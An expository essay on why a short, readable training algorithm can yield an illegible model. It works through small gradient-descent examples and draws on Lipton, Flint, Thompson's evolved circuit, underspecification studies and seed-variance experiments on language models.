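# Legibility of a training algorithm and legibility of the model it produces

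## What are the training algorithm and the model, and what would make each legible?

In machine learning, programmers write a training algorithm instead of specifying the software's behaviour directly. The algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until a program that uses them handles a collection of examples well. The model people use is that program with its weights fixed. Anyone who wants assurance that the system is safe can examine the training algorithm, the model, or the record of how the algorithm produced the model.

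The training procedure can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* gives a complete training program for a miniature language model in 200 lines of plain Python. Running it produces 4,192 weights. GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, had 1.6 billion, and Karpathy puts modern language models at hundreds of billions. He says his file contains the full algorithmic content of the larger programs, and that everything else in them is for efficiency. A full system does take more code. Willison's *nanochat* (2025) describes another Karpathy project, a ChatGPT-style system with a web interface, which has around 8,000 lines, still few enough for a patient programmer to read.

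In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Practitioners understand those lines and teach them to students, but Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They attribute this gap to how poorly knowledge of a complicated world compresses.

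### One step of training

Training needs a loss, a number that measures the model's error on its training data. Karpathy's program trains on about 32,000 first names, one letter at a time. At each position the model assigns a probability to each of 27 symbols (26 letters and a marker for the edge of a name), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the symbol that actually comes next. Full confidence in the right letter gives a loss of zero. The program then computes a gradient, which for each weight is the rate at which the loss would rise if somebody nudged that weight upward. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

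w(new) = w(old) − (learning rate × gradient)

The programmer chooses the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. Karpathy's code uses a refinement called Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients, but he notes that the plain step would take one line of Python.

When a model has only one weight, gradient descent can be worked out on paper before anyone runs it. In this example, the model multiplies its input by w, and the training data is a single example with input 2 and correct output 6. With squared error, the loss is (2w − 6)² and its gradient is 4 × (2w − 6). If w starts at 1, the model outputs 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 moves the weight to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step gives a weight of 2.28 and a loss of about 2.07. Every step removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 3, so after n steps the weight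 is 3 − 2 × 0.6ⁿ. With a learning rate of 0.3, the weight overshoots 3 by more each time and never settles, and the same happens at any learning rate above 0.25.

Larger networks use the same step, but the changes to one weight can't be worked out separately from the others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) gives the formula for a single weight, in which the gradient depends on the current values of all the weights. If the model multiplies its input by u × v, for instance, the size of the step for u depends on v. Any pair whose product is 3 now fits the example perfectly, and the starting values influence which pair training reaches.

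Programmers usually draw the starting weights at random. A seed, the number that sets off the computer's random-number generator, fixes the draw, and in Karpathy's program it also fixes the order in which the names arrive. With the seed given, nothing is left to chance, and training is a function in the mathematical sense:

weights = Train(algorithm, data, seed)

A teaching notebook, *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy*, runs the same code with the seed set to 42. The twenty invented names it prints at the end (kamon, ann, karai, jaire and so on) match the twenty in Karpathy's own post, in the same order. On big machines the equation is slightly idealised. Stein and Raidl point out that rounding errors and implementation details also affect the result, so an accurate list of inputs would include the hardware and its software.

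### Four objects

Talk of "the training" or "the AI" tends to run four objects together.

- The written rule is the training algorithm as text: the update step, the architecture (the layout of the network), the learning-rate schedule, the number of steps. For microgpt it is the file.
- The loss is one line of that text, but it needs separate treatment because people so often take it for a description of what the model does. It is a score on training data. When the finished microgpt invents a name there is no correct next letter to compare with, and the code computes no loss at all.
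- The run is one execution of the rule. Karpathy's took 1,000 steps, over which the loss fell from around 3.3 to around 2.37. A run can leave a training record behind it: code, data, seed, logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way.
- The finished model is the function that the final weights fix. In Stein and Raidl's account the architecture defines a whole set of possible functions, and a particular setting of the weights singles out one of them.

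The word "function" matters in that last item because different weights can compute the same function. In the two-weight example, u = 1, v = 3 and u = 1.5, v = 2 are different weights but the same model, since both triple the input. A claim about the weights can therefore be true of one pair and false of the other, even though both pairs produce the same behaviour.

In ordinary practice, as Stein and Raidl describe it, researchers test the trained network on examples they kept out of training. If it does well, they accept it and usually deploy it. If it does badly, they adjust the settings and train again. This test examines the finished model, but only on the inputs in the test set.

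### Readable and legible

All four objects are readable, meaning that a person can inspect them step by step. One can print the code, log every update of a run and list every weight. An object is legible when a person understands it well enough to say what it does and predict what it will do in new conditions. Being able to read every part of an object does not make the whole legible, partly because there is so much to read. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes the philosophers Beisbart and Räz as saying that humans cannot follow, in reasonable time, either the computations of training or those that lead from an input to an output.

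*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is the usual starting point for finer distinctions. It separates three things people meant by a transparent model.

Simulatability is the strictest. It requires that a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. Lipton says this depends more on a model's size than on its type. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, loses simulatability once it has enough inputs, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through than a deep decision tree.

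Decomposability requires that each input, weight and calculation have its own intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warns against relying too heavily on these explanations, because they can depend on what else is in the model. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or infancy.

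Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Lipton's example is again the linear model. Researchers know the shape of its error surface (the loss, plotted as a height above each setting of the weights) and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. For the one-weight model above, the surface is a parabola with a single lowest point at 3. Lipton says deep networks lack this transparency. Their optimisation procedures are powerful, he writes, but "we don't understand how they work", and nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

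Duede and Davey (2024) disagree with Lipton about whether training a deep network is transparent, but the disagreement is mostly verbal. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, they call the training procedure "algorithmically and structurally transparent", noting that students in a first course write their own versions of it, and call the trained network opaque. They take their terms from the philosopher K. A. Creel, who considers a system algorithmically transparent to the extent that the procedures governing its behaviour are known and intelligible. Gradient descent on a deep network meets this standard, since the update rule is a line of school calculus. It fails Lipton's standard, which requires a guarantee about where the procedure ends up. Anyone who cites either paper for the claim that training is (or is not) transparent should say which standard they mean.

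Stein and Raidl's terms avoid this clash. Learning opacity is a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training, and prediction opacity is a lack of understanding of what the finished model has learned and why it gives its outputs. They stress that secrecy is not the cause of learning opacity. A researcher with the algorithm, settings, data and source code has a complete and accurate representation of the process, but may still be unable to predict even roughly how it will go without running it. They attribute this to the dynamics of training itself. One of their examples is a network that converges when its starting weights are drawn from one bell curve, but not when they are drawn from another that differs in a single parameter.

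The same division goes by other names. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) takes the terms "training opacity" and "inference opacity" from the philosopher Søgaard and adds "update opacity", which arises when a developer replaces one version of a model with the next. What people learned about the old version may not hold for the new one.

Someone who says "we understand the optimiser", meaning the training algorithm, may mean that they can read its rule, foresee the course of training, or foresee the resulting model. In the one-weight example, a single formula provides all three, which is perhaps why textbook cases make the phrase sound safer than it is. With microgpt, a person can have one without the others. Anyone can read the rule. A careful reader can also work out the opening loss from the code, because an untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over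 27 symbols and the negative logarithm of 1/27 is about 3.3. Finding the closing loss of 2.37 requires running the program. A practitioner would rightly expect the model to produce name-like strings, based on experience with similar models, but nobody would predict "vialan" from reading the code.

Foreseeing the course of training would not make the model legible either. Someone who could calculate all 4,192 final weights in advance would still have to find out what those weights do with an unfamiliar input. Stein and Raidl think that progress on learning opacity will most likely help with prediction opacity, since the learning process produces the prediction process. This is plausible, but they offer no case where it has happened.

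### What a certificate is about

A specification states precisely what behaviour a system must or must not show. A certificate is checkable evidence that a stated object has a stated property under stated assumptions. For the one-weight model, that object could be the training rule, the training run or the model itself. A certificate for the rule could show that, on this example, any learning rate above 0 and below 0.25 brings the weight to 3. A certificate for the run could show that this weight came from this code, data and starting value, which a sceptic can confirm by repeating the run. A certificate for the model could show that the output lies between 0 and 30 for every input from 0 to 10. A person can check this last claim from the final weight alone, without knowing anything about gradient descent.

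A certificate can also cover a single output rather than any of these objects. Duede and Davey discuss the four colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved in 1977 with a program that checked 1,834 graphs over more than a month of computing. No human can survey the whole proof, but Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program was doing at every stage. Duede and Davey argue that a neural network trained to do the same job would not provide mathematical knowledge about the 1,834 graphs, even if it had never misclassified a graph in testing, because nobody would know what procedure it was carrying out. They propose having an opaque network write out a proof and running a transparent proof-checker on it. The certificate then covers only that proof, not the network or its training, and each new proof needs its own check. This approach also requires an exact standard for what counts as a valid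 proof.

Safety seldom has so exact a standard, and the loss is a poor substitute for one. Lipton remarks that a hiring algorithm ought to be legal and ethical as well as productive, but that designers typically cannot optimise directly for law or ethics. He also recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Asthmatic patients in the data had died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Had a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. Certificates that the training code was correct, that the run followed it and that the loss was low could all have been true. The fault was in what the finished model would do in a use for which nobody had written a specification. A safety certificate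 therefore has to state whether it covers the training algorithm, the run or the model, and if it covers only the algorithm or the run, somebody still has to show that the assurance extends to the model.

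## Why can a readable search procedure produce an unreadable model?

Strictly speaking, a large trained network is readable but not legible. Researchers have offered at least three explanations for how a short, clear procedure produces an illegible model. First, training selects models by score, and the score doesn't reward being easy to explain. Second, most of what the weights hold comes from the data, which is far larger and messier than the code. Third, gradient descent can produce so many kinds of model that knowing a model came from it rules out very little. People tend to conflate these explanations, but each fails to explain some cases that another does.

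### Selection by score

*Search versus design* (Alex Flint, 2020) divides engineering into two methods. In search, engineers write down an objective for scoring candidates and set up a process that tries a great many of them and keeps the best. Training by gradient descent is search, with the loss as the score. In design, engineers start from materials they understand and alternate between construction, which puts pieces together until something works, and factorisation, which rearranges the result into parts that a person can describe briefly. For example, a programmer might write one long function that calls a remote service and, once it runs, split off the piece that waits for a reply and attach a one-line note about what it does. The programmer then only needs to remember the note.

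Flint calls such a note a helpful story if it is simple, and accurate enough that people can treat the artefact as though it were that simple without being harmed or surprised. An artefact together with a helpful story is an abstraction layer. A database is one, because its users think in rows and tables and ignore where the bits sit in memory. A comprehensible artefact is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artefacts, with only a limited amount of glue joining them at each level. That limit lets an inspector check the whole artefact one level at a time without keeping much in mind at once. A network that labels pictures as cats or dogs is an abstraction layer, because people can use it knowing only that it takes in a picture and returns a label with a probability. It isn't a comprehensible artefact, because nobody knows how to divide it into parts with helpful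 stories of their own.

On this account, search builds something without factoring it into parts. A counting argument suggests that the result will be illegible. Most of the possible text files that are valid Python programs are tangled, so a process that ignores tidiness will almost always return a tangled one. Flint thinks the same is true of the possible settings of a network's weights. Only a tiny fraction of them are well organised, and even a training run that started from one of these would probably lose that organisation at the next step.

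Suppose an engineer trains a network to sort lists of whole numbers. The conditions are nearly ideal, since the right answer is exact, training examples are easy to generate without limit, and the engineer knows exactly which inputs are possible. The network passes every test. Flint would still not trust it where lives are at stake, because any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and the results give no assurance about anything beyond them. With a hand-written sorting program, the engineer can reason through the steps to check that it works for every list. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, also asks for more than test results before it approves a new aircraft. It asks the manufacturer to describe each subsystem and how it works.

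The counting argument is inconclusive because gradient descent does not pick networks at random. Tidy networks could be rare and training could still find them often. One reader of the post noted that natural selection does not favor animals that are easy to explain, yet animals have stomachs, bones and muscles whose functions a person can work out by looking. Another expected trained networks to be fairly modular too, since a search can improve one part of a modular system without disrupting the rest. Flint replied that modularity is only part of what people need to understand a system, and that biologists have studied trees for centuries without fully understanding them. Search may therefore produce legible parts, but nothing in the scoring ensures that it will.

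Another commenter asked whether an artefact works because of its story or because it passed an evaluation. In good design the story guides the building, but a story fitted to a finished model played no part in building it. The commenter thought that searching for a model and a story together would not help, because the story still wouldn't be the reason the model worked. The result might be just as bad for safety. Flint answered that an air conditioner does not run because of its manual either, and that the manual only has to describe accurately how the machine works. But he agreed that a search over pairs of models and stories gives no basis for telling a true account from a false one.

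*Search versus design* gives an example of a story that does not fully match the model it describes. Wu and colleagues trained medical networks to give outputs close to those of a decision tree, but on one task the tree disagreed with the network in 10 to 15 per cent of test cases. An inspector who read only the tree would be wrong about the network in those cases and would not know which ones they were. A certifier should therefore require separate evidence that a story about a model is accurate.

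### A circuit that nobody designed

A clear example of selection by score predates modern neural networks and does not involve gradient descent. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used artificial evolution to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in the chip's memory. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which takes 1,800 bits to configure. He wanted a circuit that would tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This was hard because the circuit had no clock and a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the periods the circuit had to compare were about a hundred thousand times longer.

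The search procedure fits in a paragraph. It starts with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loads each string into the real chip, plays the chip five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scores the string by the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. It copies the best string unchanged into the next generation and makes the other 49 from parents chosen with a preference for high scores, often splicing two parents together. It then flips an average of 2.7 bits in each of those 49 and repeats the process with the new generation.

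In the first generation, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit roughly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the behaviour looked perfect on the oscilloscope, and around generation 4,100 the last stray spikes disappeared. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones affected the circuit's performance. Only 32 of the 100 did. Several of these had no connected path to the output, and he suspected that they acted through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also depended on its temperature and its location on the chip. Thompson reports that it worked over the 10-degree range it had experienced during evolution, but its output became unsteady when he warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. When he loaded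 the best configuration into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

Thompson's explanation of the strangeness is very close to Flint's. To design such a circuit on paper, a person would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Nobody can work that way, so human designers break a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at each level. Evolution selected whole circuits by their measured behaviour, so it needed none of these restrictions.

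Two years later, in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), Thompson and Layzell studied the circuit again with many more tools. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the feedback loops that could respond to it settled into a fixed state, and the researchers could detect no activity for the rest of the pulse. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output correctly reflected the pulse's length. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy they built from separate chips reproduced this behavior. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

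Thompson and Layzell still considered it very unlikely that the circuit would drift into odd behaviour after months of use, because it resets to the same stable logic state every time the input goes high. They discovered this reset by examining the circuit and would not have learned of it from the evolutionary procedure.

The example overstates the case for neural networks in one respect. The circuit's behaviour depends on the physics of a particular piece of silicon as well as on the 1,800 bits, whereas a network's weights and code fix its function, apart from small rounding effects. Nobody has to look for hidden couplings in a network, so a large one must be hard to understand because of what its weights contain and how they are arranged.

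### Information from the data

Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to what the weights contain, and they illustrate this with two games. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, but a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, can't be beaten. Go allows more than 10^(10⁴⁸) games. Counting only the reasonably likely ones, with 800 moves and 100 options per move, still leaves about 10¹⁶⁰⁰, and nobody knows a compact way to state how good a Go position is.

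The number of games matters less here than how many rules it takes to describe good play. Three rules cover tic-tac-toe completely. The rules of good Go play are heavy-tailed, meaning that any small set of them leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books and have largely failed. A network that plays Go well has to reflect all that remaining detail somewhere, and the training code is far too short to hold it.

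The detail in everyday knowledge comes from the world. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song, but no learning rule implies any of these facts. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and seem to store more than a megabyte of information about their own language, so a system with comparable abilities would presumably need to store a comparable amount. Attempts to shrink networks that classify ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, support this to some extent. Researchers could not readily shrink the networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no more readable to a person than the originals.

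This explains why a full account of a network would be long, but not why it would be hard to follow. A telephone directory is also long, and no rule generates its contents, but anyone can say what it does and predict what they will find under a given name. By contrast, Thompson's circuit has a configuration of only 1,800 bits, was trained on two tones, and contains almost no knowledge of the world, yet two researchers with a laboratory could not completely explain it. Whether people can understand a large body of information depends on how it is organised, and selection by score does not reward organising it for human readers.

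Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may find a better way to describe trained networks. They imagine an intermediate language precise enough for a programmer to write a working image recogniser in it without training. They don't offer such a language, and they doubt that physics is an encouraging precedent for studying brains. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique.

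Their pessimism about reading trained networks dates from July 2019, before current interpretability work. They said then that nobody familiar with the available methods would claim to understand GPT-2 well. By the following year, Olah and colleagues, whom Flint quotes, were tracing how an image classifier detects circles by combining curves, and dog heads by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Flint still thought that taking a whole network apart was a long way off. The compressibility argument holds up better than the pessimism because it concerns only complete descriptions. If a network's knowledge doesn't compress, no short description will reproduce everything the network does, but people may still discover many true and useful things about it, including the one fact required for a particular certificate.

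### How little the update rule excludes

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that one common training rule, stochastic gradient descent, by itself hardly limits what kind of model can come out. Their version computes each step from a single training example. The inputs are strings of n bits and the output is one bit.

The theorem concerns what is learnable in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Take any family of functions that some algorithm, given polynomially many examples, can learn in polynomial time with accuracy α. Then there is a network of polynomial size that stochastic gradient descent will train, in polynomially many steps, to accuracy

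α − o(1)

where o(1) stands for an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. The result also holds if a little noise disturbs every update.

In the proof, Abbe and Sandon choose the network's layout and starting weights so that the gradient steps carry out the steps of the other learning algorithm. The starting weights don't depend on which function the network has to learn, and they need not depend on the family of functions either. If the number of examples and the computing time per example are both limited to a fixed power of n, a single starting network works for every family that is learnable within those limits.

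Learning parities shows how much a detail of the rule can matter. The label of each input depends on whether the number of 1s in a secret subset of its n positions is odd or even. An ordinary algorithm finds the secret positions by solving a set of linear equations. By the theorem, stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network can find them too. But suppose each step uses the gradient averaged over all possible inputs, with a tiny amount of random noise. Abbe and Sandon prove that for large n no network of polynomial size will then learn parities in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, at any reasonable learning rate. Its accuracy stays within 2^(−n/10) of 50%. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the evidence for one over another almost entirely cancels in the average. The two procedures differ in how many examples each step uses and in a tiny amount of noise, and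 someone reading the code would have no reason to suspect that this difference has such a large effect.

The theorem doesn't describe ordinary networks, because it needs starting weights built for the purpose and practitioners usually start from random ones. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that randomly initialised networks will fail on any target that correlates too weakly with what such networks compute at the start. They also concede that there may be no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with a network that emulates it. They conclude that "negative results about deep learning cannot be obtained without further constraints". A certifier who knows only that a model was trained by gradient descent therefore cannot rule out any behaviour that some efficient algorithm could learn. Ruling out a behaviour requires further facts, such as the architecture, the starting weights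 or the data.

The theorem shows only that the algorithm one of these special networks emulates can't be learned from the update rule, not that trained models are illegible. Whoever built the network would know exactly which algorithm it was emulating, and might understand the finished model very well.

### Where search gives legible results

Gradient descent produces a legible model when the model is linear and has only a few inputs. The same update rule trains large networks, and in both cases it includes nothing that favors models that are easier to explain. The linear model is readable because every model the search could have returned was readable.

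Short rule lists are another case. Flint reproduces one of the kind that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin works with, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Some algorithms search for the best-scoring list of this form. Anyone can apply the resulting list by hand, see that it treats young men differently from young women, and object before a court uses it.

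These algorithms are harder to write than gradient descent. Flint concludes that interpretability trades off against ease of implementation rather than against accuracy. Neural networks are hard to understand but have a simple optimiser, while short logical rules are easy to understand but need an optimiser that is harder to write. If that is right, a certifier who preferred the system with simpler training code would often choose the less legible model.

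How far developers can take this depends on the task. Rudin hypothesizes that interpretable models could replace most black-box models with little or no loss of accuracy, because a finite dataset usually leaves many models almost tied for best and at least one of them is likely to be legible. Flint calls the claim bold and notes that Rudin's proposal for image recognition still has opaque layers at the bottom. Lillicrap and Kording would expect this opacity, since more compressed systems tend to perform worse in complex domains.

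Sorting has a short, exact solution, so a network that learns to sort is illegible only because somebody chose to search among networks. The developer could instead search a smaller space or write the program by hand. Nobody has a short solution for recognising balloons, and a developer who insists on a short list of rules will probably get one that is legible but inaccurate.

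## Can models trained in the same way to the same loss behave differently?

They can, as a model with two weights shows. The model takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example, the two inputs are equal and the correct output is their shared value, so if both inputs are 3, the correct output is 3.

### Two inputs that always agree

If the shared value is t, the model outputs (w₁ + w₂)t, and the squared error is

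t² × (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

The gradient is 2t² × (w₁ + w₂ − 1) for both weights, so gradient descent adds the same amount to each at every step. With a small enough learning rate, the sum of the weights goes to 1, while their difference stays at its starting value. We can therefore easily calculate the final weights without running gradient descent, by subtracting the starting sum from 1 and adding half the result to each starting weight.

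| Starting weights | Final weights | Training loss | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, −0.5) | (1.2, −0.2) | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| (−0.5, 0.9) | (−0.2, 1.2) | 0 | 1 | −1.4 |

Testing on held-out examples of the same kind would not distinguish the three models, because the two inputs are equal in those examples too. On the new input (1, −1), the output is w₁ − w₂, the one quantity that training never changes. The three pairs of weights compute different functions that agree whenever the inputs are equal, whereas the different weights in the u × v example computed the same function.

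So the loss does not fix the behaviour. Someone who knows only that the loss reached zero can't rule out any output at all for (1, −1). The update rule and the starting point together, however, fix it completely. If d is the starting difference w₁ − w₂, the trained model's output for any input is

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + d × (x₁ − x₂)/2

Training that starts from (0, 0) always produces a model that averages its inputs, although the loss does not favor averaging. This is a small example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of the models that fit the data rather than others.

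Nobody has a formula like this for a large network, so researchers train the same network several times, changing only the seed, and compare the results.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of misleading data. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Getting the best possible score on those images requires using the ink, so any well-trained model would share the fault. The pneumonia model that gave asthmatics a low risk had the same kind of fault. In an underspecified problem, a sound model scores as well as an unsound one,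 and details that nobody thought important determine which one training returns.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from early data. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 1.2 with a D of 1. But in the model, infections peak at about 30 per cent of the population in the first case and about 1.5 per cent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, they found that the starting value of D determined the forecast.

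The two-input example also has a close counterpart in medical genetics. Many genetic variants almost always occur together in groups, so a linear model can predict a trait using any one variant from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure that differed in which variant they used from each group. All did about equally well on British patients, but their accuracy varied much more on patients classed as non-British, and a model's rank in the first population was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135). These models are linear, so illegibility does not cause this variation.

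In one experiment on deep networks, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, each with a different random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would do. Copies with similar accuracy also made different mistakes. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16 per cent of the ordinary images and 51 per cent of a harder set that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

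Pixelation also cut the average accuracy by 56 points, to 19.7 per cent. That drop is far larger than the spread between copies, so most of the weakness was common to all of them. But changing the seed produces only a small part of the range of models that fit the data, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar but weaker evidence in medical models. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and performance varied more between versions on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. In a similar experiment with a skin-condition classifier, chance could explain most of the extra variation within groups of patients with the same skin type. Only the results for type IV on a standard scale of skin colour suggested a systematic difference, and D'Amour and colleagues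 describe that analysis as exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, from scratch with five seeds. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a narrower task) 20 times. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. But when a sentence mentioned a profession, some models relied much more than others on stereotypes about who does that job. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining seed tended to cluster together, so differences that arose in pretraining persisted through fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that a result on such a test describes one trained model, and that claims about an architecture or a learning algorithm require several seeds.

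### Language models from different seeds

BERT is small and old by current standards, and researchers have since run larger comparisons on models that generate text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size used the same code, settings and documents, but differed in their starting weights and in how the documents were arranged into batches. Accuracy was generally consistent across runs of the same size. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both were at the largest size and had sudden spikes in the loss during training.

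Individual answers were much less consistent. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds fell from about 0.7 early in training and settled at about 0.5, even though the models became more accurate. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models from the same family, using five seeds at each size, and measured how much their probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) differed. At first, all the models learn roughly how common each token is, and their predictions become more similar. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, as the models begin to use context, their predictions diverge sharply, even though every model's loss is still falling. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly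 become more similar again, but those of the smallest models never do.

The remaining disagreement between models trained from different seeds is small on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", and larger on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the models' predictions differ more after training than before. The models agree most where the next token is easy to predict, so much of the variation probably occurs where they are unsure anyway. This is somewhat reassuring for a certifier, but safety tests are least likely to cover rare inputs.

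Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need to reach a certain size before it learns stable probabilities. If the trend continues, the largest models could vary less between seeds than the ones they tested. Their largest model has 410 million weights, roughly a thousandth the size of a modern system, so this is a long extrapolation. Direct evidence is scarce because each extra seed means paying for another training run. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across seeds are rare even for fine-tuning, which is cheaper.

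*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) provides some evidence from models with 3 billion weights. It tested whether a language model benefits from first being trained on artificial sequences. Across three seeds, the model without this stage averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a range of tasks, and adding the stage raised the average by between 1.7 and 1.9 points each time. On a test of grammar, however, the score without the stage varied by 1.6 points, and the effect of adding it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so an experiment with only one seed could have found either a loss or a gain.

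Other work finds less variation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed had a mean of 0.061 and a median of 0.020, but was at least 0.16 in a tenth of cases. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the internal development of a small language model and reported an "astonishing degree of universality" in the model's large-scale structure across four seeds. It also found differences between seeds that it could not explain, because it studied only one seed closely.

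At the other extreme, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model fine-tuned under two seeds. Both versions were right 60 per cent of the time, but only 20 per cent of their predictions overlapped. This is the lowest overlap possible, since two models with that accuracy must both be right on at least 20 per cent of the questions, so it is a poor guide to the typical case.

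Measurement error complicates all of these comparisons. Van der Wal and colleagues saw large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but they suspect that these came from small, poorly made tests rather than real differences in bias. The same doubt applies to the BERT results, though random error alone would not have made models from the same pretraining seed cluster together. Average scores on broad tests seem fairly stable across seeds. Answers to particular questions are much less stable, and narrow tendencies, such as reliance on a stereotype, may be as well.

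### The same answers from different algorithms

Two networks can also behave identically but work differently inside. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. The networks they compared learned to answer all 3,481 possible questions correctly.

Both networks placed the numbers around circles. One added the angles of the two numbers, as when counting hours forward on a clock. Zhong and colleagues call this method, which was already known from earlier work, the Clock. The other network took the point midway between the two numbers. All the midpoints for a given answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. This method is called the Pizza because the lines divide the disc into slices.

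The methods leave different traces in the scores that a network gives to each candidate answer c. For inputs a and b, on a circle whose spacing is w, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, so that a pair that is opposite on one is not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, while the Clock network's was still perfect.

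The two networks in the main comparison had different architectures, so it does not show two seeds producing two algorithms, though people sometimes cite it that way. The Clock network was a standard transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. In the Pizza network, Zhong and colleagues had replaced attention, the component that lets a transformer weigh parts of its input against each other, with a constant. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. Someone who knew the attention strength and the width could therefore often have predicted the algorithm. Whether a network would use circles at all was less predictable. Only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others used lines or more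 complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

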